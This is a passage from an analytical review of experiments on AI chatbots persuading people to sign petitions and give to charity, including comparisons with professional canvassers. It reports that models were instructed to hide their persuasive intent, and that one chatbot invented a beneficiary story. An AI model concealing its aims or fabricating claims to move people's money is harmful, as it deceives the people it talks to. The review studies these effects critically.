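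The conversation increased the amount going to the malaria charity by 46.6 per cent, and the fixed message increased it by 28.7 per cent. *Increasing the effectiveness of charitable giving with AI-generated persuasion*, a preprint by the same team on what is almost certainly the same experiment, reports 1,949 participants, where the conference version has 1,952, and a 45.9 per cent increase from the conversation. These are relative increases, so they can't be compared directly with the 4.9 points in the political study. If people in the control condition gave the malaria charity 20 cents of the dollar, an increase of 45.9 per cent would add about 9 cents, and if they gave it 40 cents, it would add about 18.

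The whole dollar went to charity whatever the participant decided, so every extra cent for the Against Malaria Foundation was a cent less for the participant's favourite charity. The experiment shows that a chatbot can change where people send a gift, but it can't show whether a chatbot makes them give more. Caffier and colleagues cite the preprint as evidence that chatbot conversations "led to higher charitable donations", which is accurate for the malaria charity but could easily mislead readers about total giving.

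The fixed message achieved more than three fifths of the increase that the conversation did, and the conversation moved only about 13 per cent more money to the malaria charity than the message. White and colleagues attribute the conversation's advantage to personalisation in their conference abstract, but emphasise compelling evidence in the preprint. The comparison can't show which explanation is right, because a conversation is tailored to the person, can answer objections, and usually contains more information and takes longer than a fixed message.

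Conversations are not always more effective than messages in other settings either. Noels and colleagues found mixed results in their survey of research up to October 2025. One large experiment on political attitudes found chatbots substantially more persuasive than static text, but two others found no advantage. A study that tried to encourage environmentally friendly habits found no significant change in reported behaviour from either chatbots or static text.

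No other team seems to have repeated White and colleagues' experiment. The GiveWell result is the nearest thing to a follow-up, and it is consistent with the finding that chatbots can redirect charitable money. Where the money goes depends on what the chatbot argues for. In White and colleagues' experiment, persuasion moved money towards a charity known for its cost-effectiveness, while in the other experiment it kept money away from GiveWell, which looks for such charities.

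### Eight ways to turn opinion into action

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues ran Study 2 in March 2026 with 9,950 participants to find out which kinds of conversation work best, a question Study 1 had left open. They kept six of the causes and replaced the other two with economic inequality and care for children with disabilities. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, again instructed to hide their persuasive intent.

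The researchers randomly assigned about 1,000 people to each of eight strategies and 2,000 to a neutral conversation. Random assignment avoids the reverse causation that may have affected the human dialogues.

| Strategy | What the model tries to do |
|---|---|
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and moral outrage with vivid images and accounts of injustice |
| Implementation intentions | Get the person to plan exactly when, where and how they will act |
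| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values |
| Commitment escalation | Lead the person from shared values to a stated intention and then a pledge |
| Anticipated regret | Ask the person to imagine how they will feel if they do nothing |
| Information about the issue | Supply facts, evidence and expert findings about the cause |
| Information about impact | Show how one person's action leads to a measurable result |
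| All combined | Use any of these, as the model sees fit |

All eight raised petition signing, by between 16.2 and 23.7 percentage points compared with a neutral chat. The differences between them were small, and some of the gap between the best and the worst is probably noise. In groups of this size, chance alone could easily have separated the highest from the lowest by 4 or 5 points even if all eight had been equally effective.

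Even the weakest strategy did better than the average of 12.8 points in Study 1. This may be because the researchers designed the new strategies to produce action. But the set of models and two of the causes also changed, and people weren't randomly assigned to one study or the other, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Study 2 doesn't show which strategy raises the most money. Its only financial outcome was how participants allocated 25p, which they could direct to the sponsor, to GiveWell or to neither. That is closer to White and colleagues' dollar than to a donation from a person's own bonus. A strategy that works well for getting signatures may not work as well for getting money. For instance, planning when and where to act might help with tasks that people tend to put off, but participants in these studies could donate with one click while the question was on the screen.

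### Why changed minds did not predict action

Earlier research had shown fairly clearly that facts and evidence make a chatbot more persuasive. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment in which telling a model to use facts and evidence changed attitudes more than storytelling, moral reframing or any other strategy tested. In another experiment, telling a model to argue without facts cut its effect by more than half.

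Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues also found that information was what changed people's opinions about a petition, but the two information strategies had no special advantage in getting people to sign it. The correlation between a version's effects on attitudes and on signatures was only 0.05 in Study 1 and 0.18 in Study 2, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship.

The correlations compare versions of the chatbot, not individuals. Knowing that one version changes opinions more than another is little help in guessing which will get more people to act. This is compatible with the fact that people normally sign petitions they agree with.

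A chatbot's effects on attitudes and on signing can differ because they may occur in different people. For example, a woman who cares deeply about farm animals might rate her support for the petition at 7 out of 7 before the conversation. Her rating stays at 7 because the scale goes no higher, but she signs because the chatbot has made the petition feel urgent. A man in the same study might move from 2 to 4 after hearing some striking facts, which leaves him neutral, and he doesn't sign. A researcher who measured only attitudes would detect the effect on the man but not the one on the woman, and measuring only signatures would give the opposite result.

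Consistent with this, the rise in action came mainly from people who already supported the cause before the conversation. Political scientists call this mobilisation, or getting people to act on views they already hold. The man in the example needs a reason to change his mind, so facts may work best for him. The woman already has her reasons and needs a prompt to act, which several quite different strategies might provide.

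Estimation error may also explain part of the result, because errors in either measure of a version's effect pull the correlation towards zero. In Study 1, the researchers compared only 15 versions, so the observed correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to +0.5. The similar result in Study 2 is more convincing because the team had committed to the analysis in advance. Even so, if the eight strategies barely differed in their effect on signing, there was little variation for attitudes to predict. It is safe to conclude that attitude change is a poor guide to action, but showing that the two are unrelated would require more versions and more precise estimates.

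White and colleagues' results appear to conflict with this, because evidence did change what their participants did with money. The two findings are compatible because the participants faced different decisions. Someone dividing a dollar between two charities will give it all away, and a fact about which charity does more good bears directly on how to divide it. Someone asked to sign a petition has to decide whether to do anything at all. People donating from their own bonus have to decide both whether to give and where, so it isn't obvious which result better predicts what they will do.

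Supporters in the control condition had the same chance to sign and donate, but fewer of them signed, so the chatbots did more than provide an opportunity. If the extra donations, like the extra signatures, came mainly from existing supporters, then the chatbots raised giving mostly by mobilising people who already agreed with the cause but would not otherwise have donated. That would still be a real effect, but an ordinary one, since charities have always sent their appeals to people who are likely to be sympathetic.

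The experiments provide little evidence that chatbots can make people fund causes they oppose, which is different from increasing how much they give. The experiments also used small sums, which limits what we can infer about larger gifts.

### Written appeals and the effect of disclosure

Experiments with written appeals provide some of the evidence missing from the chatbot studies. Caffier and colleagues compared posts written by GPT-4.5 with posts written by people, either students trained in behavioural science or members of the public who could earn money for effective appeals. In both experiments, which had 658 and 642 participants, participants donated slightly more of their ten-cent bonus in response to the AI's posts.

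This result shows that the AI wrote somewhat better appeals than these particular people. It doesn't show that AI increases giving, though it is sometimes taken as evidence of that. Each participant saw posts for six charities on one page, three written by the AI and three by people, so nobody decided how much to give without seeing any appeals. All the charities drew on the same ten cents, so a penny given in response to one of the AI's posts could have been money the participant would otherwise have kept or given to a charity whose post a person wrote. How much the six posts together added to giving is unknown.

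The second experiment, reported in *AI helps until you say it does*, did test whether appeals raise donations. Niu, Wang and colleagues gave people fundraising letters written by AI or by humans, in some cases edited by the other. All the versions increased donations by similar amounts when the letter didn't mention AI. When the researchers disclosed that AI had been involved, the increase disappeared, even for letters that a human had written and AI had only edited.

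If the same were true of chatbots, much of the 4.9-point effect might depend on who or what people believe they are talking to. This is far from certain, because a reader who discovers that AI wrote a charity's letter may feel misled about who is asking, whereas someone who opens a chat with a chatbot may know what it is from the start. Noels and colleagues report that labelling a message as AI-written usually makes it less persuasive, but in some studies the label made little difference, particularly when the message suited the reader's personality.

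A chatbot could also disclose that it is a machine but hide that its purpose is to get a donation. Niu and colleagues told people that AI had helped to write the letter, which was openly a request for money. In the political experiments, the models concealed that they had a goal. To measure how each disclosure affects giving, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a chatbot that discloses neither fact, one of them or both, and then let them decide what to do with their own money.

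## Do chatbots raise more than professional fundraisers?

In the most direct test so far, an AI raised about three times as much extra money as professional fundraisers did. Hackenburg and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a British fundraising firm, ask strangers to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, people gave 21.3p more on average after talking to the AI and 6.6p more after talking to a canvasser. But the canvassers had to type their appeals. Some months later, the researchers could detect no effect of either conversation.

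The AI's effect is also more than four times the 4.9 percentage points that chatbots achieved in the petition experiments. The most obvious reason is that Opus asked for money rather than signatures, although the charity, the bonus and the model also differed.

### The contest

The researchers tried to give the canvassers a good chance. They picked Save the Children because AppcoUK had raised £824,297 for it from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023, an average of £36.50 each. They paid the canvassers £140 an hour, briefed them a week ahead and offered prizes of £1,000, £750, £500 and £250 to the four who did best. They told the AI to explain what individual gifts achieve, an approach that had already worked in the petition experiments.

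The results cover 2,888 persuadees, each of whom took part once. The canvassers held 1,020 of the conversations, or about 57 each. The other persuadees talked either to Opus or, in the control condition, to an AI about a neutral subject. Comparison with the control group isolates the effect of persuasion slightly less well for the canvassers than for Opus, because talking to a human might affect giving even if nobody mentions being human.

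The team estimated the effects with a statistical model that compares the average percentage of the bonus donated in the three groups. It adjusts for each person's age, political ideology, and support for the charity and willingness to donate before the conversation. Because assignment was random, the adjustment mostly removes noise. The model also accounts for differences in skill between canvassers. Otherwise, it would treat 57 conversations with one gifted canvasser as 57 independent pieces of evidence about canvassers in general.

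The only AI fundraiser tested was Opus 4.6 with one particular prompt, so the result may not apply to other models or prompts. Dropout is unlikely to explain the result, since only 3.5 per cent of matched persuadees left before deciding about the donation, and the rates were similar in all three groups.

### Two sets of figures

The first version of the paper, from June 2026, reported a smaller lead for the AI than the November revision does. The June version's headline, that AI was nearly three times as effective as canvassers, still circulates.

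| Comparison | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| AI against neutral chat | +17.2 pp | +21.3 pp |
| Canvassers against neutral chat | +6.4 pp | +6.6 pp |
| AI against canvassers (95% interval) | +10.8 pp (6.4 to 15.1) | +14.7 pp (11.3 to 18.1) |

The estimate for the AI rose by four points, while the estimate for the canvassers hardly changed. It is unclear why. Adjusting differently for age or earlier support wouldn't normally change the result of such a large randomised experiment by this much, so the data or who was included may have changed, but this is a guess. The revised figures are the ones to use, but they describe the same contest, so they don't count as a second confirmation.

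The gap in pence is more reliable than the ratio because the ratio depends heavily on the canvassers' effect, which is uncertain. In the first version, the interval for that effect ran from 0.0 to 12.8 points, so the data were barely inconsistent with the canvassers having had no effect. If their true effect were 2p, an AI effect of 21p would be about ten times as large, but if it were 12p, the AI effect would be less than twice as large.

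### Three times the effect is not three times the money

The ratio also compares only the increases over the control group. How much more money the AI collected in total depends on what people would have given anyway, which can be roughly estimated from the published gaps.

The AI led the canvassers by 6.0 points in the proportion of people who donated and by 12.9 points in the average gift among donors. These leads can produce the overall gap of 14.7p only if at least two thirds of the people the canvassers tried to persuade gave something. Across the combinations that fit these figures, people in the control condition gave between 22p and 52p on average, and the AI's total was between a quarter and a half higher than the canvassers'.

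For example, suppose that 77 per cent of the people who talked to a canvasser donated, and these donors gave 67p on average, while 83 per cent of those who talked to the AI donated, and gave 80p on average. Including people who gave nothing, the average donation is about 52p for the canvassers and 66p for the AI. If the control group's average is about 45p, the AI increased donations by 21p per person and the canvassers by 7p, but the AI collected only about 29 per cent more per person than the canvassers did. About 10p of the AI's lead over the canvassers comes from larger gifts and the rest from additional donors.

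This reconstruction treats the published estimates as exact, which they aren't. It also depends on the revision, since the June gap of 10.8 points, with the same two margins, would put the control group's average below about 26p. Still, a high level of giving would not be surprising. In the ten-cent experiments by Caffier and colleagues, 90 per cent of people gave something the first time and 77 per cent the second.

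### Why the ratings say little about the method

After the conversation, persuadees rated their partner on 14 items covering the same seven persuasion strategies that the petition experiments had compared. They rated the AI higher than the canvassers on every item. They also found it more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to, and thought it had made stronger arguments and taught them more.

Hackenburg and colleagues caution against using these ratings as evidence of what each side said, and the ratings themselves support this caution. The AI was instructed to explain the impact of a gift, but its lead on that strategy was only the third largest, at 10.3 points. Its largest lead, 15.0 points, was on helping people plan when, where and how they would act, even though there was very little to plan, as the donation was minutes away and on the same screen. People who enjoyed a conversation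 or found it convincing may also rate its other features highly.

Opus may have drifted into other strategies, and the people it talked to may have noticed. Checking this would require coding the transcripts without knowing how much each person donated. The ratings are better evidence that people liked talking to the AI, which is interesting because one might have expected professional canvassers to rate higher on empathy, even if they rated lower on facts.

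### Four and a half months later

About four and a half months after the conversations, the researchers gave people a new £1 and again measured how much they donated. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on these donations.

The effect may not have fallen to zero, because an experiment of this size would probably not detect a lasting difference of 2p or 3p per person, even if everyone came back for the follow-up. But the experiment should have detected a difference close to the original 21p, so most of the AI's effect must have gone.

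The effect had faded by the follow-up, which matters to a charity because a donor who gives every year is worth far more than one who gives once. The follow-up doesn't show why this happened. People may have forgotten what they learned about Save the Children, or remembered it but felt they had already done their share. There was also no detectable backlash, which we might expect if many of the people who were persuaded had come to resent the original request.

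### Was it a fair fight?

The experiment's text-only format favored the AI. Canvassers who normally talk to people can use tone of voice and see when someone is losing interest. In the experiment, they could only type to strangers they couldn't see, and they weren't allowed to paste in prepared text. The AI could produce a long, polished reply almost at once, while a canvasser took longer to write a short one.

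Most of the canvassers, however, had already taken part in an experiment in which they tried to change people's opinions on British policies. The paper's totals imply that 20 different canvassers took part in the two experiments, with 19 in the first and 18 in the second, so 17 must have been in both. Those 17 would have had about 50 typed conversations each before they started asking for donations, but without any feedback on how persuasive they had been.

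The study also didn't test how well canvassers get a stranger to stop and listen, which they may be especially good at. Its participants were paid to talk and couldn't leave until the second exchange. The result is therefore good evidence that Opus is better at raising small sums in a typed conversation that has already begun, but weak evidence about who would raise more on a doorstep or by telephone.

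The comparison still matters. Charities and campaigns use text messages, so an AI can be useful to them without being good at door-to-door fundraising. It can also hold thousands of typed conversations at once, which 18 canvassers can't do however skilled they are.

### Does the AI win by saying more?

In the experiments on political opinions, the AI's advantage seemed to depend on how fast it could produce text. The people being persuaded rated their agreement with one of ten policies, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age, before and after a conversation. The AI moved opinion 5.9 points further than the canvassers, and 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, four of whom had been world champions. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies averaging 54 words, while the AI produced replies averaging 294 words in under a second.

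Hackenburg and colleagues tested this explanation by limiting the AI's replies to about 51 words and making people wait about 92 seconds for each one. They compared the restricted and unrestricted AI with 43 of the debaters, who had come back after two four-hour coaching sessions. In those sessions, the debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The unrestricted AI beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points. The estimated difference between the restricted AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to +1.6.

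Conversations with the slowed AI lasted just as many turns, so shorter conversations don't explain its losses. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Persuadees gave ratings about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, but they found it more human.

This is strong evidence that throughput matters for changing opinions, because the researchers randomly assigned people to the fast or the slow version. It is less clear that the number of facts caused the effect, because the restriction changed the length, speed and content of the replies all at once. Across the groups, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasion, but this is a comparison of a handful of averages, and groups that made more claims differed in other ways too.

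The explanation doesn't fit the coached debaters well either. After coaching, they made about 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation, a 54 per cent increase, which implies a rise from about three to between four and five. Their persuasiveness didn't improve significantly. The slowed AI made about 12 claims, more than twice as many as the coached debaters, but was no more persuasive. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or something other than the number of claims compensated for having fewer. The count also doesn't show how many of the claims were true.

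There are further reasons not to assume that the AI won the donation contest in the same way. That experiment didn't include a slowed AI, so it has no equivalent test. In the petition experiments, facts were good at changing opinions but had no special advantage in getting people to act. And unlike someone who opposes raising the pension age, someone deciding whether to help Save the Children probably agrees with its aims already, so more arguments may make little difference.

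On the other hand, Opus was following a fact-based prompt when it raised 21p more than a neutral chat. Facts about what a pound can do might also help explain why its donors gave more of the pound. But the experiment didn't test Opus with a different prompt, so we can't tell whether the facts were responsible or whether it would have raised as much by being charming. Adding a slowed version of Opus to the same contest would show how much of its lead over the canvassers depends on throughput.

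### When the AI only gives advice

Maier and colleagues also compared an AI with humans in conversations about giving and found no advantage for the AI. In their lottery study, some people talked to a human adviser instead of a chatbot about how to split the £97 prize. Those who talked to a human allotted an average of £28.30 to charity, and those who talked to the chatbot allotted £25.80. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the team calculated that the data were about five times as likely if the two kinds of adviser had the same effect as if their effects differed.

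The chatbot shared facts about the charity more often than the human advisers did, and it was much more likely to give reasons for its recommendations. It also affirmed what people were doing in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for the humans. So an AI can be better informed and more agreeable than a human without getting people to give more. The advisers' goal may explain the difference, because their job was to advise and Opus's was to raise money. But the studies also differed in the charity, the size of the sum, and whether people were sure to receive it.

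### Written appeals

Caffier and colleagues' experiments remove most of the AI's advantage in writing speed and volume, because every appeal was limited to 280 characters and readers saw only the finished text. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the six posts each participant saw. In the first experiment, 16 students wrote the others. In the second, 164 members of the public wrote them, competing for $10 bonuses for the ten most successful posts.

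The AI's posts raised more money in both experiments. In the first, an AI post received an average of 14.2 per cent of the bonus and a human post 12.7 per cent. In the second, an AI post received 13.3 per cent and a human post 10.5 per cent. Over three posts of each kind, the AI's posts raised less than half a cent more per participant in the first experiment and a little over 0.8 cents more in the second.

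The AI won the first experiment with slightly shorter posts, which averaged 36 words, compared with almost 39 for the students' posts. The AI's posts also used longer words and more moral language, were more positive in tone and were harder to read. Any of these differences might have helped, but the researchers didn't vary them one at a time. The students weren't professional fundraisers, so the result can't show whether a charity would do better to replace an experienced copywriter with AI.

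The team also tested personalisation, which people often expect to be a major strength of AI because a model can write a different appeal for each reader at almost no cost. They sorted participants into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Each person saw some posts written for their own group, some for no particular group, and some for a very different group. An older, religious, right-leaning man, for instance, might see posts aimed at young, non-religious, left-leaning women.

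In the first experiment, personalised posts raised no more than generic ones. In the second, they raised 13.7 per cent of the bonus per post, against 11.1 per cent for generic posts. Caffier and colleagues suggest that personalisation worked better the second time because the human writers were addressing people like themselves, while the students who wrote the human posts in the first experiment had to address groups they didn't belong to. That could explain an improvement in the human posts but not in the AI posts, which the team reused from the first experiment. Yet the benefit of personalisation in the second experiment didn't differ significantly between AI and human posts. Chance may account for some of the change.

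Posts aimed at the wrong group got fewer likes and lower ratings when the AI had written them, but the effect on money was less consistent. In the second experiment, these mistargeted AI posts raised 11.0 per cent per post, about the same as generic posts. Personalisation gave the AI no clear advantage over the human writers in either experiment, so it doesn't explain why the AI's posts raised more.

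Public opposition might make charities hesitate to use AI in their appeals. YouGov's *Bots for good?* describes a survey of 2,097 people in the UK, 59 per cent of whom opposed AI-personalised donation appeals. Only 14 per cent found appeals based on a donor's previous giving acceptable, according to Civil Society's *Public mostly opposed to charities using AI for personalised appeals, survey finds* (2026). Survey opinions are a poor guide to how people will respond to an actual appeal, particularly if they can't tell that an AI wrote it. Caffier and colleagues didn't tell their readers which posts an AI had written.

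People don't necessarily refuse an appeal they know comes from an AI, though much may depend on the wording. Chicago Booth's *Who's asking?* describes three studies in which participants knew when an AI had generated the appeal. In the first, with 345 people, those who read a first-person story from an AI fundraiser intended to give an average of 69.8 out of 100 tokens, compared with 44.8 for those who read a third-person version. Stated intentions probably overstate what people would pay, but the 25-token gap suggests that results vary widely between AI fundraising methods.

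## How far do small gifts in paid studies show real persuasive power?

Small gifts in paid studies are good evidence of which of two persuaders is stronger, but poor evidence of how much money either could raise from the public. This is because participants give away money they have only just received, in a setting they have reason to trust, after a conversation researchers pay them to have.

A control condition removes some effects of the study's design. If a feature of the study adds 10p to everyone's gift, it cancels out when the groups are compared. But a feature still affects the comparison if it influences only the people who met a persuader, or if it changes how well persuasion works.

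### Unearned money

People tend to be freer with money they didn't work for, which economists call a windfall. *Easy come, easy go* (Carlsson, He and Martinsson, 2013) tested how much this matters with 211 students at a Beijing university. Each student received 50 yuan (about $7) and could give any of it to a Chinese anti-poverty charity. Half got the money as a gift, while the rest earned it by answering a 20-minute questionnaire.

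The team also varied the setting. Some students came to a classroom for what they knew was a university study. Others dealt with staff in supermarket uniforms, who presented the study as the shop's own campaign. Everyone decided in a private booth. The table gives the average donation share in each group.

| Setting | Money received as a gift | Money earned |
|---|---|---|
| University study | 74% | 29% |
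| Supermarket | 37% | 19% |

Much of the difference came from people who gave everything. In the university study, 61 per cent of students gave away the whole windfall, but only 7 per cent gave away all they had earned.

A study bonus probably falls somewhere between a windfall and earned money. It comes on top of the pay for taking part, but some participants may see it as part of their wages. In the 2020 test of the chatbot Jessie, people gave from the $2 they were earning for the task, which is closer to earned money.

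The control group also has windfall money, so any extra generosity it causes in both groups cancels out. The effect of persuasion may still depend on where the money came from. Carlsson and colleagues don't settle whether a windfall raises all gifts by the same amount, but their results suggest it doesn't. Moving from the supermarket to the university raised giving by 37 percentage points when the money was a windfall, but by only 10 when students had earned it. If the effect of persuasion shrank in the same proportion, the 21p that Claude Opus 4.6 added to gifts from a £1 bonus would be about 6p from an earned pound. This is only an illustration, because persuasion may not work like a change of setting, but windfall money is more likely to inflate the effect than to reduce it.

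### Guessing what the researchers want

Participants may also give because they think the researchers hope they will, which psychologists call a demand effect. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) proposes deliberately strengthening this effect by telling some participants that the researchers expect high gifts and others that they expect low ones. If these hints are stronger than any that participants would otherwise have picked up, the undistorted result should lie between the two groups' results.

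De Quidt and colleagues tested how people respond to hints about what researchers expect or want, using eleven standard tasks and about 19,000 online participants. In one task, the dictator game, one person divides money with another who has no say. People gave away 31 per cent without a hint and 38 per cent when the instructions said that the researchers expected them to give more than usual. In a stronger version, the instructions said "You will do us a favor" by giving more, and giving rose from 28 to 43 per cent.

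One mild sentence moved gifts by 7 points, more than the 4.9 points chatbots achieved in the petition experiments. Using real money doesn't seem to prevent this. Where the team compared real and imaginary stakes, people responded to the hints about equally in both cases.

A control group removes a demand effect only if both groups have the same idea of what the researchers want. In the chatbot experiments, they probably don't. When the donation question appears, someone who has just chatted about recycling has few clues about the study's purpose, while someone who has spent ten minutes hearing about Save the Children can easily guess it. This would bias the estimated treatment effect upwards.

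The same method can put bounds on a treatment effect. For the lower bound, researchers compare a persuasion group given hints to donate less with a control group given hints to donate more. For the upper bound, they reverse the hints. The table below shows what the bounds would be if people in the chatbot studies responded to hints as the dictator-game players did. Those players' responses to high and low hints differed by 6.3 points when the hints were mild and 18.3 points when they were strong.

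| Comparison | Measured effect | Bounds with mild hints | Bounds with strong hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI fundraiser against neutral chat | +21.3 pp | +15.0 to +27.6 | +3.0 to +39.6 |
| Canvassers against neutral chat | +6.6 pp | +0.3 to +12.9 | −11.7 to +24.9 |
| Petition chatbots against neutral chat | +4.9 pp | −1.4 to +11.2 | −13.4 to +23.2 |

These numbers come from a different game and leave out ordinary sampling error, so they are only a rough guide to scale. On that scale, demand effects are unlikely to explain away the AI fundraiser's result, but they could plausibly account for most of the other two.

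De Quidt and colleagues consider the mild hints strong enough for most experiments, because few researchers reveal their hypothesis so openly. A persuader who asks for money comes closer to the strong hints, but that request comes from the persuader, not the researchers. People also give partly to please fundraisers outside studies, so only the wish to please the researchers would disappear there. A donation alone doesn't show whom the participant was trying to please.

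Demand effects may also be smaller on Prolific, where Hackenburg and colleagues recruited their participants. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments there, including a dictator game, with 2,254 people in total. The researchers told some participants the hypothesis, which changed what they thought the study was about but not how they behaved. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, an overview of the research, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with such effects.

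Hackenburg and colleagues have a further argument against demand effects in their experiments on political opinions. Months after those conversations, 1.9 points of the AI's original 12.9-point effect remained. They point out that this is hard to explain if people had merely been saying what the researchers wanted to hear. The same argument can't be made for donations, because the effect on them was no longer detectable at follow-up.

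### Trust and paid attention

In the Beijing experiment, students gave twice as much of a windfall when they knew they were in a university study, even though the charity, the booth and the people running the experiment were the same in both settings. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that people may feel more closely watched in a laboratory. Another possible reason is that students trust a university's request for money more than a supermarket's.

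Prolific participants have similar reasons for trust. They can assume that a research team has checked the charity and will pass on the money, and they don't have to give anyone their card details. A chatbot that sent the same people an unsolicited message would first have to convince them that it wasn't a fraud. The control group also trusts the researchers but doesn't hear the persuader's claims. If trust makes those claims more believable, it increases the treatment effect, and subtracting the control group's average donation doesn't remove the increase.

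Participants in the opinion experiments were poor at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that their partner had "lied or made things up". People may be just as bad at spotting false claims elsewhere, so the experiments don't show how much trust in the setting contributed.

Getting people's attention is a bigger obstacle for anyone who wants to apply the results. At £12 an hour, ten minutes of a persuadee's time costs about £2, more than nine times what the AI fundraiser added to the average gift. The control group doesn't correct for this, because the researchers paid its members to talk as well. The treatment effect is an average over people who had the conversation, but a charity needs to know the effect per person approached. If two in every hundred visitors to a charity's website stayed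 to talk and then responded as the study's participants did, the AI's 21p per conversation would be less than half a penny per visitor.

That calculation could be too pessimistic, since people who choose to talk to a charity's chatbot may be unusually willing to give. But they may also be the people who would have given anyway. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle for AI that tries to move people to act is getting them to engage, rather than finding the right technique.

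### Ceilings and floors

Some features of these studies can hide persuasion. In *Will you donate money to a chatbot?*, Novozhilova, Huang and colleagues (2024) told 76 students that they would enter a raffle for $10. The students then chatted with what looked like a chatbot on a mock-up of an animal rescue charity's website, but was a researcher in another room typing from a script. The researcher asked how much of the $10 they would like to donate.

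Some students talked to "Benji", a chatbot that had an avatar and claimed to have worked for the charity for two years. Others talked to a chatbot with no name or history. The script used either statistics or a story about a cat that lost a leg. Benji's name and history had no significant effect on willingness to donate.

There was hardly any room for an effect, because 81.6 per cent of the students were willing to give the full $10. The average was $8.66, so persuasion could have added at most $1.34. Promising the full amount also cost each student only about 13 cents on average, since there was one prize among 76 people. Without a control condition, we can't tell whether the supposed chatbot persuaded anybody.

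A £1 bonus also limits how much people can give. Someone Opus could have persuaded to give £5 counts the same as someone who would have stopped at £1. This biases the estimated treatment effect downwards, and comparing with the control group doesn't correct this, because more people reach the limit after persuasion than after a neutral chat. The minimum of zero hides some persuasion too, since someone who goes from disliking a charity to almost wanting to support it still gives nothing.

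The petition experiments offer a little evidence of how the effect changes when participants can give more. Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots added 8p to the average gift across all bonuses, and 12p when the bonus was £2 or £4. If the four bonuses were equally common, the effect with the 50p and £1 bonuses was about 4p. Quadrupling the average bonus, from 75p to £3, therefore roughly tripled the effect in pence. That is mildly encouraging for a fundraiser, but £3 is far below the £36.50 that donors gave on average through AppcoUK, the firm that supplied the canvassers.

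### Real, ostensible and imagined gifts

In some studies, the money doesn't reach a charity, or doesn't exist. Akbulut and colleagues let people give part of a real bonus to an organisation the researchers had invented. For participants who believe the organisation is real, giving costs as much as a real donation, but the decisions of those who suspect a trick are less informative.

Hypothetical gifts are weaker evidence than real ones because they cost the giver nothing. *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (2026) compared real and hypothetical choices among 1,195 people online. The hypothetical choices clustered more tightly around an equal split, and a replication with £5 and 308 people had the same result. Perhaps many people know that giving half is respectable and choose it when no money is at stake.

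Research is mixed on whether using real money makes people less generous. An earlier version of the paper, *Paying 1 or nothing in dictator games* (2024), cites five studies that suggest it does and two that found no significant difference. Even if people gave the same average amount with real and imagined money, a persuader's effect on imagined gifts could differ from its effect on real ones. In the dialogues from 2019, well over a third of the people who promised a donation then paid nothing, which is a good reason for caution.

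Role-play is even further from a real gift. *Zero-shot Persuasive Chatbots with LLM-Generated Strategies and Information Retrieval* (Furumai, Legaspi and colleagues, 2024) describes PersuaBot, a chatbot designed to persuade without making things up. A language model first drafts a reply, which the system splits up by persuasion strategy. It then checks the factual claims against the charity's website. If a claim lacks support, the system looks for a true fact that serves the same strategy. In one example, the model had invented a poor girl called Maria whom Save the Children had helped return to school. PersuaBot replaced her with two sisters from the charity's website who were injured by a landmine in Yemen.

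To test it, the team had 160 crowd workers role-play conversations about donating to Save the Children, with 40 assigned to each of four chatbots. The workers then rated their chatbot from 1 to 5. PersuaBot scored 3.9 for persuasiveness. The same language model without the extra steps scored 3.5, a chatbot designed by hand for this task scored 3.3, and one built mainly for factual accuracy scored 3.1. Fact-checking supported 94.3 per cent of PersuaBot's claims, compared with 76.1 per cent for the unaided model.

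The accuracy result suggests that a chatbot can drop invented stories without becoming less convincing. The persuasiveness result is harder to interpret. Furumai and colleagues defined a persuasive reply as one that aims to change the user's thoughts or beliefs, so a worker could give a high score to a chatbot that tried hard and failed. With only 40 people per chatbot and ratings that varied widely, the 0.4-point lead over the unaided model could also be due to chance.

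The PersuaBot study reports no donation amounts, and nobody in its role-play had money to lose. One worker found the unaided model slightly irritating because it asked for a donation in every message. That irritation might matter much more when real money is involved. PersuaBot's rating is evidence of how people perceive a conversation, but they can rate a pitch highly without being willing to donate.

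### What a canvasser's conversation cost

The contest between Opus and the canvassers used real gifts, but it would have been a terrible way to raise money. The researchers paid the canvassers £140 an hour, and the median conversation took ten minutes:

£140 × 10/60 = £23.33 per conversation

The canvassers raised donations by a measured 6.6p per conversation. Over all 1,020 conversations, their pay comes to about £23,800 and the extra donations to about £67, so the researchers spent roughly £350 on canvassers for every extra £1 that reached Save the Children. The spending figures exclude the prizes, the time canvassers spent waiting for a partner and what the researchers paid the persuadees.

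The loss depends on two numbers the researchers chose, so it doesn't show that canvassers are a waste of money. They set the pay high so that the canvassers would try hard, and they limited each gift to £1, so even a canvasser who persuaded everyone to give the full amount would have lost more than £22 per conversation. If each gift were £36.50, a canvasser on £140 an hour would cover that pay if about two conversations in three produced a gift. No one in the study had the chance to donate £36.50, so the results don't show how often that would happen.

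The AI's 21p has the same limitation. Software costs far less than £140 an hour, but a charity can't estimate its income by multiplying 21p by the number of conversations a chatbot could hold. Its net income also depends on who agrees to talk, how much they can give, whether they give again and what it costs to reach them. The 7p and the 21p are suitable for comparing the two persuaders because they are measured on the same small scale.

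### Field evidence

All the chatbot donation results described so far come from research studies. None comes from a trial in which a charity used AI to ask members of the public for their own money, so they don't directly show how much an AI fundraiser would raise.

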